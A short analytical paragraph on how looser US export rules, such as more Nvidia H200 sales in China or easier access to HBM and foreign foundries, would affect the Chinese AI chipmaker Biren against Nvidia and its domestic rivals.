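The effect of looser American rules on Biren would depend on which rules changed. More H200s in China would give Biren's customers a better alternative, particularly for training, where its current chips seem strongest. Easier access to HBM or foreign foundries would let Biren make better chips, but its Chinese competitors would probably benefit too. Biren gains most when Nvidia cannot sell in China, larger Chinese suppliers cannot meet demand, and its own suppliers still deliver.
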